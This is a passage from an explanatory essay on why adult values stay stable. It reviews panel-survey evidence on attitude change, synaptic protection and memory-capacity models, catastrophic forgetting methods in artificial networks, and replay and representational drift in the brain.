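$E(y_3)$ is the expected third answer, and $\alpha$ is a constant that accounts for any shift shared by everyone. $\beta$ measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, from 0 if people answer at random to 1 if they are perfectly consistent. $\varphi$, the important number, is the share of the weight that falls on the second answer. For someone who answers 3 and then 5, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the model predicts a third answer of 5 if $\varphi = 1$, so the change has lasted. If $\varphi = 0.5$, it predicts 4, the average of the two, because each earlier answer is an equally good guide to the baseline.

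Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same adults three times over four years. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and for most questions $\varphi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6. It was higher (0.62) for the question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered that question, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview by chance. The actual number was 147, and Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 as people who changed lastingly.

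That is probably an undercount. If 37 people had changed permanently and the other 220 had only wavered, half of the 220 would have repeated their new answer by chance, which again gives a total of 147. Even so, 37 people are less than 2% of the sample.

Lasting change in adults was more common on gay rights, where public debate and the position of leading politicians shifted during those years. It was also more common for public behaviour such as going to church, perhaps because new churchgoers make friends who help them keep the habit. Kiley and Vaisey found fairly consistent evidence of an age difference on 22 questions. On most of these, people aged 30 or under changed more, and on some, including whether people can be trusted, there was no evidence of lasting change after 30. But older people changed more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children,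 which many people may not think seriously about until their own parents are old.

The test has limitations, and some of them favour the settled model. Noise pushes $\varphi$ towards 0.5, because a misread question looks like a temporary change of mind. People who change so often that their shifts don't last until the next interview also look settled. The test also cannot detect mean-level change shared by everyone, because $\alpha$ absorbs it.

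Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, returned to the same questions with a method that fits all three answers together. They analysed three groups of participants separately, giving 536 combinations of question and group ("variable-panels"). A settled-dispositions model fitted best in 71% of these and an active-updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Of the questions put to all three groups, 69 favoured settled dispositions in every group. Only three, on reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home, favoured active updating in every group. The gun question is a useful check on the method, which correctly identified lasting change there, since a gun someone has bought stays in the house until they get rid of it.

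The 71% is the share of cases where the data gave no good reason to add lasting change to the model. It is not the share of Americans with settled values, and some people may have changed even on those questions. In the 2020 paper, about 60% of the questions showed at least some updating. One reason for the difference is that the earlier analysis pooled the three groups, so lasting change in any one of them could count as updating for the whole question. Vaisey and Kiley add that a few more or fewer people could change which model is preferred for a question. They take this as a sign that the evidence for updating is weak even where the updating model is preferred. It also makes the percentages a poor guide to how much people change.

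### How much adults change

Four years is a short time to look for slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running surveys from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and other parts of personal culture. Lersch's model gives each person their own starting level and slope, so one person can become steadily more religious while another becomes less so. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that Lersch's model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, the settled-dispositions model for 112, and active updating for none, with the rest inconclusive.

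This reverses Vaisey and Kiley's result much less than it appears to, because the changes are small. According to Edelmann and colleagues, people in Lersch's data moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. Long surveys with many participants can detect very small trends, so a model that allows for change will do better on most measures even if the change is slight. Lersch also describes lasting change as small relative to the stable differences between people, and finds that answers fluctuate substantially from year to year.

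Edelmann and colleagues therefore stopped asking which model wins and measured how much lasting change there is. They combined the data from both sides of the debate, which gave 609 questions from seven surveys. For each question they divided the variation in people's answers into stable differences between people, $V(D)$, lasting change within people, $V(C)$, and leftover fluctuation. Their measure is the share of the systematic variation that comes from change:

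$$\omega = \frac{V(C)}{V(C) + V(D)}$$

For example, if stable differences make up 60% of the variation, lasting change 6% and fluctuation 34%, then $\omega$ is 6 ÷ 66, or about 9%. The median across questions was 9.4%, and the highest figure was 26%. Lasting change mattered most for questions about life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders, where the thing people were judging could change. It mattered very little for religious identity, views on gender roles and support for civil liberties. On more than 80% of the American questions, it also mattered less for people with a college degree, though college may not be the cause, since graduates differ in many other ways.

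Both sides now agree that adults make some lasting changes on most questions, that these changes are usually small compared with existing differences between people, and that much of the apparent change from one survey to the next soon disappears. A later version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 610 questions, describes the field as having converged on low rates of lasting change for most elements of personal culture.

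Researchers have not settled how much of an adult's outlook dates from youth. A figure of 9% for change does not mean that the other 91% was fixed by the age of 20, because Edelmann and colleagues' measure counts everything that happened before someone joined the survey as a stable difference. If a woman became much less religious at 45 and joined at 50, the measure would not count that as change. The model also treats change as a straight line, so a shift that later reverses counts as fluctuation. When the researchers dropped the last round of each survey, the share due to change usually fell, which suggests that it would keep growing if surveys ran for longer. Edelmann and colleagues still think most differences between adults probably begin before 18, but they say that testing this would take more surveys that follow people through childhood and adolescence.

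Small changes can also add up over a lifetime. A person whose values shifted in the same direction by 0.07 standard deviations a decade would move about a third of a standard deviation in 50 years. That change is noticeable, but it would not reverse most people's priorities.

Agreement about how much adult values change doesn't explain why they change so little. Edelmann and colleagues leave open whether adults seldom meet situations that would change them permanently, or meet them but have become less able or less willing to change. People also partly choose their situations, so stable values may owe as much to a stable way of life as to anything fixed in the brain.

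## First explanation: the brain protects stored connections

Adult values may last because the synapses that store old learning become hard to change. On this view, the brain keeps learning throughout life, but mostly by changing other synapses, so someone who learned as a child to value honesty can take up the piano at fifty without disturbing that value. Neuroscientists use the term "consolidation" for the processes that make a new memory last, both those within single synapses and those that transfer memories between brain regions. This explanation relies on changes within synapses, especially metaplasticity, which is change in how readily a synapse changes. A synapse can become more resistant to change without becoming stronger.

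### How synapses lose plasticity

Repeated stimulation can strengthen a synapse almost at once, but the effect fades within hours unless the neuron makes new proteins to stabilise it. Neurons make most of their protein in the cell body, far from most of their synapses, so they need a way to get it to the few synapses that need it. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) describes the synaptic tagging and capture hypothesis, which proposes how this happens. Under this hypothesis, stimulation strengthens a synapse and leaves a temporary chemical tag there. The neuron then makes the proteins and distributes them widely, but only tagged synapses capture them, which stabilises the new strength.

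Frey and Morris reported the original evidence in *Synaptic tagging and long term potentiation* (1997). They stimulated two separate inputs to the same group of neurons in the rat hippocampus. Weak stimulation normally strengthens synapses for less than three hours. But it had a lasting effect when the researchers had already stimulated the other input strongly, apparently because a tag at the weakly stimulated synapses let them capture proteins the neurons had made in response. The tag wore off in less than three hours. The hypothesis also predicts that the strong stimulation can come second if the tag is still there, and Frey and Morris tested this in *Weak before strong*. Whether a synapse keeps a change therefore depends partly on what else happens to the neuron within a few hours.

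Even a stabilised synapse has to replace its molecules. CaMKII, an enzyme that helps to strengthen synapses, lasts only about 30 hours, and no molecule known to take part in plasticity lasts a lifetime (Fusi, 2017, *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory*). In 1984 Francis Crick suggested that old molecules could pass their state on to new ones. For example, if most of the CaMKII at a synapse is switched on, it could switch on each new molecule that arrives, and if most of it is off, new molecules would stay off. The group could then keep its state for much longer than any single molecule lasts.

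The BCM rule, which Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro proposed in 1982, describes another kind of metaplasticity. In a common form of the rule, the change in a synapse's weight is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y\,(y - \theta)$$

where $x$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $y$ is the activity of the receiving neuron, $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta$ is a threshold. Active synapses strengthen when $y$ is above the threshold and weaken when it is below. The threshold itself slides up after the receiving neuron has been very active and down after it has been quiet. Suppose an input makes the neuron fire 12 times a second. If the threshold is 10, the active synapses strengthen, but if a busy period has raised it to 15, the same input weakens them.

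The sliding threshold stops synapses from strengthening without limit, which would ruin any stored memory. But it applies to the whole neuron, so it can't protect only the synapses that hold an old memory. Zenke and Laborieux report that experimenters have had some success in finding such a threshold, but have also found many forms of metaplasticity at individual synapses that don't fit a threshold shared by the whole neuron.

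Plasticity can also fall across a whole brain region as an animal grows up. A critical period is a stretch of early life in which experience affects a circuit unusually strongly. If experimenters keep one of a kitten's eyes closed for several weeks, the other eye takes over most of the visual cortex, and the kitten sees poorly through the closed eye even after it reopens. The same treatment has little effect on an adult cat. Part of the reason seems to be a mesh of proteins that forms around some neurons towards the end of the critical period, since dissolving this mesh in adult rats restored some of the lost plasticity. The adult brain therefore seems to suppress some of the plasticity it is still capable of. People's political attitudes also seem to change most easily in youth, but nobody has shown that values have a critical period.

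### Spines that could last a lifetime

If protected synapses store old learning, some synapses should last as long as the learning does. *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories* (Yang, Pan and Gan, 2009) reports good evidence of this in the mouse cortex. The researchers imaged spines in living mice before and after the animals learned to run on a rod that turned faster and faster. Two days of training increased new spine formation in the motor cortex by about 5 to 7%, in both one-month-old mice and adults. Running a similar distance on a slowly turning rod had no such effect.

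More than three quarters of the new spines disappeared within two weeks, but those that lasted were closely linked to skill. Across mice, the share of spines that formed in the first two days and were still there after a week correlated with running performance (0.93). The total number of new spines accumulated by then did not predict performance (−0.13). Mice that lost more old spines also ran better (0.94). Learning therefore removed some established connections as well as adding new ones, so any protection in the motor cortex was far from complete.

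Most adult spines nevertheless lasted a long time. In the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, 86% of the spines of four-month-old mice were still there five months later, or 83% if the mice lived in an enriched environment. From observations lasting up to 18.5 months, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 90% of adult spines had an average lifetime of 90 months in standard housing and 71 months in enriched housing. Mice live for only about 36 months, so these figures are extrapolations from a slow rate of loss. At those rates, $e^{-36/90}$, or 67%, of the long-lived spines would last 36 months in standard housing, and 60% would in enriched housing. Other researchers have estimated that 50 to 70% of cortical spines are persistent, well below the 90% estimated here.

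Younger mice lost spines much faster than adults. Only 78% of the spines present at one month of age were still there a month later, a bigger loss than adults had in five months. Yang and colleagues project that 48% of the spines present at one month would last for the rest of the animal's life, or 37% in enriched housing. This supports the idea that early connections that survive youth become hard to remove. But adults formed new spines about as readily as young mice when learning, so their cortex could still change.

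There is less evidence that new learning leaves permanent spines. Two of 42 new spines in the motor cortex were still there after three months, and two of 50 in the whisker area were still there after five months. Yang and colleagues estimated from how new spines built up that about 0.8% of those formed each day last 73 to 80 months on average. By the end of a mouse's life, the spines left from two days of learning would be about 0.04% of the total, which is still around 2 million spines.

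Mice that practised on the rod for a week at one month of age were still better at it than untrained mice at four months, even though they had lost about 30% of their early spines by then. Training them again on the same task caused no significant increase in new spines, but training them on a different task did. The surviving spines may have held the skill, but we would expect the same result if the brain had rebuilt the memory in the meantime.

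*The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines* describes more direct evidence from an experiment by Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues. A day after animals had learned a movement task, the researchers used light to shrink the spines that had grown during learning, and the animals performed worse. The skill therefore depended on the enlarged spines one day after training, but the experiment can't show whether it would still depend on them months later.

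### Why simple synapses forget quickly

A mathematical argument suggests that a brain without some form of protection would forget very quickly. Fusi considers $N$ synapses, each of which is either weak or strong. Every new memory calls for some synapses to become strong and others weak, and each synapse makes the required change with probability $q$, the learning rate. Changing a synapse erases whatever older memories had stored in it. A synapse escapes change by one later memory with probability $1 - q$, and by $t$ later memories with probability $(1-q)^t$, which is close to $e^{-qt}$ when $q$ is small. The strength of the original memory is therefore about

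$$M(t) = q\sqrt{N}\,e^{-qt}$$

Here strength means how clearly an observer who could see every synapse would be able to tell the memory apart from the random effects of all the others. If the memory becomes unreadable when $M$ falls to 1, its lifetime is

$$t_{\max} = \frac{1}{q}\ln\left(q\sqrt{N}\right)$$

With a million synapses and $q = 0.1$, a memory starts at a strength of 100 and becomes unreadable after about 46 later memories. With $q = 0.01$, it starts at a strength of only 10 but lasts for about 230 later memories. Slowing learning further to $q = 0.001$ doesn't help, because the memory starts at a strength of 1 and is lost immediately. The best choice of $q$ gives a lifetime of about 370 memories.

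Adding synapses doesn't help much either. The human brain has around $10^{15}$ of them, but even if all of them took part, the lifetime at $q = 0.1$ would rise only from 46 memories to about 150. Theorists missed this problem in the 1980s because their models let synapses grow stronger without limit, whereas a biological synapse is thought to have no more than 26 distinguishable strengths. According to Fusi, the problem became apparent when a team led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip, and new memories overwrote old ones so fast that the network could store practically nothing.

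### Synapses with a hidden history

In 2005, Fusi, Drew and Abbott proposed a solution called the cascade model. Each synapse is still either weak or strong, but it also has a hidden level that sets how easily it switches. If a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, it can move down a level, which leaves its strength the same but makes it less likely to weaken later. If each level halves the chance of switching, a synapse ten levels down is about a thousand times less likely to switch than one at the top. A synapse that does switch returns to the top level, where it is easy to change again.

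At any time, some synapses learn quickly while others retain what they have stored. In the cascade model, a memory starts strong and fades roughly as $1/t$, which is much slower than exponential decay in the long run.

*Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) improved on this by modelling a synapse as a row of connected beakers. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, so strengthening the synapse adds liquid there and weakening it removes some. Liquid flows between neighbouring beakers until their levels are equal, but each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each connecting tube is half as wide, so changes take longer and longer to reach the later beakers. After a brief change to the first beaker, flow to or from the later beakers brings it back towards its earlier level.

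In this model, memory strength falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so a memory a hundred times as old is a tenth as strong. Memory lifetime grows as $N/\log N$, where $N$ is the number of synapses, so a million synapses give a lifetime of about 72,000 memories. The table compares the models using formulas that Fusi gives.

| Synapse model | Starting strength grows as | Fades as | Lifetime grows as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
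| Simple, fast learning | $\sqrt{N}$ | $e^{-qt}$ | $\log N$ |
| Simple, slow learning | Does not grow | $e^{-qt}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| Cascade | $\sqrt{N}/\log N$ | $1/t$ | $\sqrt{N}/\log N$ |
| Benna–Fusi | $\sqrt{N/\log N}$ | $1/\sqrt{t}$ | $N/\log N$ |

These formulas leave out constant factors, so the 72,000 is a rough guide and isn't strictly comparable with the 46 and 230 for simple synapses. The difference in how lifetime grows with the number of synapses is more reliable. With a hundred times as many synapses, lifetime would be about 75 times as long in the Benna–Fusi model, but only 23 memories longer for simple synapses at $q = 0.1$. Memories in the Benna–Fusi model do become weaker, though, unless strengthening and weakening are fairly evenly balanced.

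All these calculations assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. There is some evidence that complex synapses also help on real tasks. Zenke and Laborieux describe an experiment by Kaplanis and colleagues, who trained a program to alternate between balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling blocks. The program relearned the previous task faster with Benna–Fusi synapses than with ordinary ones, which left it unable to relearn pole-balancing at all after learning to catch blocks.

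### Protecting the weights of an artificial network

Engineers have used similar ideas to reduce catastrophic forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most for earlier learning. Training on a new task then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $w_i^*$ is the weight's value after the old task, $\Omega_i$ is its importance and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. Importance depends on how much the network's outputs would change if that weight changed.

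The two-weight network from earlier shows what the penalty can and can't do. Learning the "skill", an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), moved its weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) and left the "value", an output of 1 for (1, 1), off by 0.5. With an equal penalty on both weights, as strong as the pressure to learn the skill, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w_1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 0.5)^2$$

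The lowest point is at (0.75, 0.5), where the skill output is 0.75 and the value output is 1.25, so each is off by 0.25. A stronger penalty would only shift more of the error from the value to the skill.

Elastic weight consolidation would penalize changes to both weights equally here, because the value depends equally on both. To reach (1, 0), which satisfies both targets, $w_2$ has to fall as $w_1$ rises, and a penalty that treats each weight separately discourages both changes.

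The method works much better when the weights differ in importance. Suppose instead that the value requires an output of 0.5 for the input (1, 0), and the skill requires an output of 1.5 for (1, 1). Training on the skill alone would raise both weights to 0.75 and make the output for (1, 0) too high by 0.25. The value now depends only on $w_1$, so elastic weight consolidation holds $w_1$ at 0.5 and lets $w_2$ rise to 1, which meets both targets.

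Zenke and Laborieux find it hard to see how real synapses could calculate this measure of importance, which also requires a separate step after each task. Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke and colleagues introduced in 2017, comes closer to something a synapse could do because it needs only information available at the synapse. During training, it keeps a running total of how much changes to each weight have reduced the error. A weight counts as important if it reduced the error a lot while moving only a little. But like elastic weight consolidation, the method needs a signal when one task ends and the next begins.

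Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks*, avoided this requirement with a method based on the cascade model. Each weight in their network is either +1 or −1, but it also has a hidden number that grows as training keeps pushing the weight in the same direction. A push in the opposite direction has less effect when the hidden number is larger. At the setting they used, such a push has 24% of its normal effect when the hidden number is 1 and about 2% when it is 2.

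The networks trained on six tasks in turn. In each task, they had to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled in a different way. The table gives their accuracy on the first and last tasks at the end of training. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Method | First task | Sixth task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 9.2% | 97.4% |
| Protecting weights at random | 29.0% | 96.8% |
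| Slowing all learning with each new task | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Cascade-style protection | 96.9% | 97.3% |

Slowing all learning is roughly what happens when plasticity falls across a whole brain region after a critical period. It preserved much of the network's performance on the first task, but less than selective protection did, and it made the network slightly worse at the last task. If brains work similarly, a general loss of plasticity with age would help keep old values but impair new learning, and protecting particular synapses would work better. The networks and tasks were simple, however, so tests on language models are a better guide to whether such methods can protect a model's values.

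Protecting old connections can also use up a network's capacity for new learning. Rahman, Bose and Chakrabartty (2023), in *On-device synaptic memory consolidation using Fowler-Nordheim quantum-tunneling*, report that a network using elastic weight consolidation fails near its capacity, much as an overfilled Hopfield network does, and also can't store new memories. Cascade models avoid this by letting old memories fade. So a system that learns for decades probably can't protect everything, and which values last would depend on which connections it protects.

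### Does protection explain stable values?

The direct evidence for protected synapses comes from animals learning simple tasks, such as running on a rod. No study has traced a human value to particular synapses, so nobody can check whether those synapses are unusually hard to change. A value that guides choices in many situations probably also depends on far more of the brain than a single movement does.

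Values also differ from the memories in these models because people act on their values again and again, while the models predict how long a memory lasts after the brain stores it once. In the cascade model, repeated strengthening moves synapses to deeper levels, so a value that someone acts on every day could become very well protected. But frequent practice might also preserve a value without this protection, by restoring whatever has faded.

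Kiley and Vaisey found that adults' answers to many survey questions vary around a settled baseline. A synapse in the Benna–Fusi model would behave similarly, because its slower parts pull it back after a brief change. This is only an analogy, since a survey answer depends on vast numbers of synapses and on how the person reads the question.

Human forgetting also tends to follow a power law (a curve such as $1/t$ or $1/\sqrt{t}$), as the complex models predict. But Fusi points out that a mixture of fast and slow simple synapses also produces a power law, so we can't infer from the curve's shape that synapses have hidden levels. He adds that memories last much longer if each one changes only a small fraction of the synapses, because they interfere with each other less. The brain probably does this to some extent, which would reduce but not eliminate its need for protection.

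*Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* (Rais and Wiegert, 2026) reports an experiment in living mice that both supports and challenges the protection view. Rais and Wiegert used light to activate neurons in one part of the hippocampus and recorded the responses of individual spines in another, every four days for 16 days. Spines that responded were larger and lasted longer than those that never did, as expected if strong synapses are better protected. But only 19.7% of the 929 spines were present throughout, and fewer than one in five of the responsive spines responded in more than one session. Still, the share of spines responding on each dendrite stayed about the same.

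Some of this variation may come from the method, because a synapse doesn't transmit every signal and the recordings could have missed weak responses. The experiment also covered only the hippocampus, where spines turn over much faster than in the cortex. Even so, the dendrites' overall input stayed steady while the individual synapses supplying it changed. Protecting individual synapses can't explain this. The brain would have to compensate for lost or weakened connections with new or stronger ones.

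## Second explanation: the brain keeps rebuilding what it stores

A memory could outlast its synapses if the brain replaced each lost connection with another that did the same job. On this view, an adult's honesty lasts because the brain keeps restoring the pattern behind it, so no particular synapses need to survive. But a new synapse carries no record of what the old one stored, so the brain needs some way to fit it into the existing pattern. The main candidate is replay, in which the brain reactivates earlier experiences while it learns new things.

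### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, based a theory of replay on what happens after damage to the hippocampus. Surgeons treating a patient known as H.M. removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he had great difficulty remembering anything new, or anything from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. Rats showed a similar pattern. Those that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning something performed at chance when tested, while those that lost it after a longer delay did much better. Ordinary forgetting can't explain this, because the rats that did better had had more time to forget.

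In McClelland and colleagues' theory, the hippocampus learns fast and the cortex learns slowly. The hippocampus stores a compressed record of an event by making large changes to its synapses. When part of the event comes up again, or during rest and sleep, the hippocampus completes the record and reactivates the original pattern of activity in the cortex. Each reactivation changes the cortex's synapses a little, until the cortex can produce the pattern without help. This can take many years, since in some severe cases hippocampal damage has disrupted memories formed 15 or more years earlier.

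On this theory, the cortex has to learn slowly because fast learning would overwrite what it already knows. McClelland and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that robins can fly. They then taught it that penguins are birds that swim but can't fly. Training on the penguin facts alone was quick but interfered strongly with what the network had already learned. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned more slowly but with far less interference.

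Repeated reactivation can also change what a memory contains. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone at a family party who watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on television. If the brain later reactivates Armstrong's words in many different contexts, without the party, the cortex will retain only the words. A value might form in a similar way, from what many experiences of honesty and dishonesty have in common. That would explain why people can hold a value without remembering where they got it, but it extends the theory beyond the facts and events it was meant to explain.

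### What mixing does in the two-weight network

The two-weight network from earlier shows why mixing old and new examples works. Training on the "skill" alone, an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), spoiled the "value", an output of 1 for (1, 1). Suppose that training starts again from (0.5, 0.5), but each round now includes one step of training on the skill and then one on the value, with the same step size of 0.5. In the first round, the skill step raises $w_1$ to 0.75, which pushes the value output up to 1.25. The value step then lowers both weights by 0.125, and the value output returns to 1. After $n$ rounds, the weights are

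$$w_2 = 0.5 \times 0.75^n, \qquad w_1 = 1 - w_2$$

| Rounds of mixed training | Weights | Skill output (target 1) | Value output (target 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.625, 0.375) | 0.625 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.719, 0.281) | 0.719 | 1 |
| 10 | (0.972, 0.028) | 0.972 | 1 |
| Many | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The network ends at (1, 0), with no error on either item. It learns the skill more slowly than when it trained on the skill alone, reaching 0.719 after two rounds instead of 0.875. With the penalty on changing important weights, it could never have reached (1, 0). Replay makes this possible because it lets every weight change, as long as the old output is restored.

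Replay works here because one pair of weights meets both targets. As *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* points out, nothing guarantees that weights that solve a new task will also solve an old one. If the new training required an output of 0 for (1, 1), no weights could meet both targets, and the output would swing between 0 and 1 with each step. So replay can protect a value against interference from unrelated learning, but it can't reconcile the value with training that contradicts it.

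According to *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, engineers turned to replay after other remedies for catastrophic forgetting, such as making a network's internal activity sparser, had helped only in specific cases. Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, told R&D World that McClelland and colleagues' theory inspired parts of the networks that learned to play Space Invaders and Breakout at a human level. These networks stored recent play in a memory buffer and trained on it in mixed order, so that no single run dominated the learning. Such a buffer holds exact records, whereas the brain has to replay its past from synapses that are themselves changing.

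### Replay during sleep

Researchers have recorded replay in the hippocampus mainly during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of coordinated activity. *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025) reports an experiment in mice on whether this replay affects memory. The researchers recorded large groups of hippocampal neurons while the mice slept and tracked their pupils, which repeatedly narrowed and widened during non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements). Recent experiences dominated the replay while the pupils were narrow, and older memories replayed mostly while the pupils were wide.

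The researchers then disrupted ripples as they occurred. Disruption during the narrow-pupil periods made the mice worse at recalling recent memories, but disruption during the wide-pupil periods had no effect on behaviour. Interfering with the sleeping brain therefore can't alone explain the poor recall, and replay probably does help new memories to last. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* describes other experiments in which cutting ripples short impaired memory and prolonging them improved it.

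Theorists had suggested that the brain mixes old and new memories by replaying them in random order, but the mice in this experiment replayed them in separate stretches of the same sleep. The experiment also supports the rebuilding view less than it may seem to. If old memories needed constant replay to survive, disrupting their replay should eventually damage them, and the researchers found no such damage. Old memories may be able to go without replay for a while, but the experiment is evidence that replay stabilises new memories, not that it maintains old ones.

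Replay also occurs in people. *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation* reports that people's brains replayed items they had seen before a rest period, and did so more strongly during ripples in non-REM sleep. Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026), in *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, found replay in 25 people who took short rests while learning a sequence of movements. More frequent replay accompanied larger improvements over the rests early in learning, though this is only a correlation.

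### The same behaviour from different neurons

The brain can also keep a behaviour steady while the neurons involved change. Technology Networks' *How do we retain memory in a constantly changing brain* describes a 2017 experiment by Driscoll and colleagues in which mice ran through a virtual maze. A visual cue at the start indicated whether to turn left or right at a T-junction to reach a reward. The mice kept performing the task in the same way, but the information individual neurons carried about it kept changing.

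*Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) uses recordings from the posterior parietal cortex of mice that were already almost perfect at the task. A decoder, a program that infers information about the task from neural activity, was trained on one day's recordings and did worse on days further from that day. This is representational drift, in which the set of neurons that responds to something gradually changes while behaviour stays the same.

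Drift can be harmless because many sets of connections produce the same behaviour. The value in the two-weight network requires only that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0) all work, and the weights could drift along that line indefinitely without affecting the value. Once the network must also perform the skill, only (1, 0) works. But a similar network with a thousand weights could meet two such constraints and still drift in 998 independent directions.

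### Why random drift might strengthen a memory

Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, propose that this wandering makes memories more robust. In their model, a neuron's activity depends on its total input $v$ as follows:

$$\Phi(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \le 0 \\ v & \text{if } 0 < v < 5 \\ 5 & \text{if } v \ge 5 \end{cases}$$

A neuron with an input below 0 is silent, and one with an input above 5 is already firing as fast as it can. In both cases, a small change in input makes no difference to its activity.

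An example with two such neurons shows why drift favours this insensitive state. Suppose their activities add up to the network's output, which should be 4. Both neurons could be active, with inputs such as (2, 2) or (3, 1). Or one could have an input of 4 while the other is silent, with any negative number as its input. If inputs can fall as low as −10, the settings with both neurons active form a line about 5.7 units long, while those with one silent neuron form two lines of 10 units each. A network that moved at random among all these settings would have one silent neuron about 78% of the time.

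Silent neurons protect the memory from disturbance. If new learning raises both inputs by 1, the output of a network at (2, 2) rises from 4 to 6. The output of a network at (4, −3) rises only from 4 to 5, because its second neuron stays silent. Natrajan and Fitzgerald found the same effect in simulations with 12 neurons. The share of neurons that responded to small changes fell early and then stayed low, although which neurons responded kept changing. New memories did less damage to old ones that had drifted than to old ones that had not.

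But insensitive neurons are also hard to train. Training finds small changes that reduce the error, but if the inputs are (−3, −2), a small change to either has no effect on the output, so training can't find one that helps. Natrajan and Fitzgerald solve this with a step they call allocation, which makes existing neurons responsive to the new input before training begins. In one of their examples, allocation sets the two inputs to (4, 4) and training then brings them down to (2, 2), which gives the correct output of 4. Later drift tends to silence one of the neurons and make the new memory robust too.

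If this is right, changes in a brain's connections could help preserve its memories, without the protected synapses of the first explanation. But the benefit depends on how far inputs can vary. If they couldn't fall below −1 in the two-neuron example, one neuron would be silent only about 26% of the time. Allocation also leaves old memories completely undisturbed only if the network adjusts its weights using knowledge of all past, present and future inputs. Natrajan and Fitzgerald don't claim the brain literally does this. They think a temporary rise in how readily neurons fire is a more plausible mechanism, though it would typically somewhat damage older memories.

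The model only allows drift between settings that give the correct output, which is a bigger limitation for the rebuilding view. It shows how drift could help a memory, but not what would stop a real brain from drifting into settings that ruin the memory.

### How reactivation can replace lost synapses

Fauth and van Rossum (2019), in *Self-organized reactivation maintains and reinforces memories despite synaptic turnover*, simulated a process that could do this. Their network had 240 neurons, with up to 16 synapses between each pair. They repeatedly stimulated three groups of 30 neurons in turn. Neurons that are active together strengthen their connections, so each group became a tightly connected assembly that served as a memory.

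Synapses in this model form at random. Each vacant site gains a synapse at an average rate of one a day, whether or not it belongs to an assembly. But the weakest synapses last only about an hour on average, while the strongest last about a month. If new synapses form at rate $b$ and disappear at rate $d$, the share of sites with a synapse settles at

$$\frac{b}{b + d}$$

With $b$ at 1 per day, this is 97% for synapses that stay at full strength ($d = 0.03$) and 4% for those that stay weak ($d = 24$). When the network rests, each assembly reactivates spontaneously through its surviving synapses. A new synapse that happens to connect two of the assembly's neurons quickly becomes strong and so tends to survive, while new synapses elsewhere soon vanish.

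In the simulation, the assemblies exchanged about 10% of their synapses every day and still grew stronger. At the model's lowest rate of loss, fewer than one in 50,000 of the original synapses would survive a year, so a year-old memory would depend almost entirely on replacements. Three minutes of rest was enough to maintain strong connections through up to 20 hours of other activity. Without rest, the assemblies decayed within days. When Fauth and van Rossum stopped synapses from forming or disappearing, the memories survived for about 100 hours, until an unusually long period without rest destroyed them all. Turnover made the memories safer in this model because it let the assemblies add connections.

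*Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* describes a model in which each assembly of neurons gradually exchanges members with others until none of its original neurons remain. An observer who follows the assembly from moment to moment can still identify it.

Fauth and van Rossum's model doesn't rely on the hippocampus, which fits with H.M. keeping old memories after losing much of his. But an assembly that has decayed too far can no longer reactivate and is lost for good. This suggests that a long period without sleep should erase many memories, which it normally doesn't. Fauth and van Rossum propose that quiet waking moments may provide enough reactivation, or that some synapses may belong to a stable pool. A stable pool would mean that the brain combines protection with rebuilding. That also seems to fit the cortex best, since many spines there last for months while others come and go.

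### Other explanations of drift

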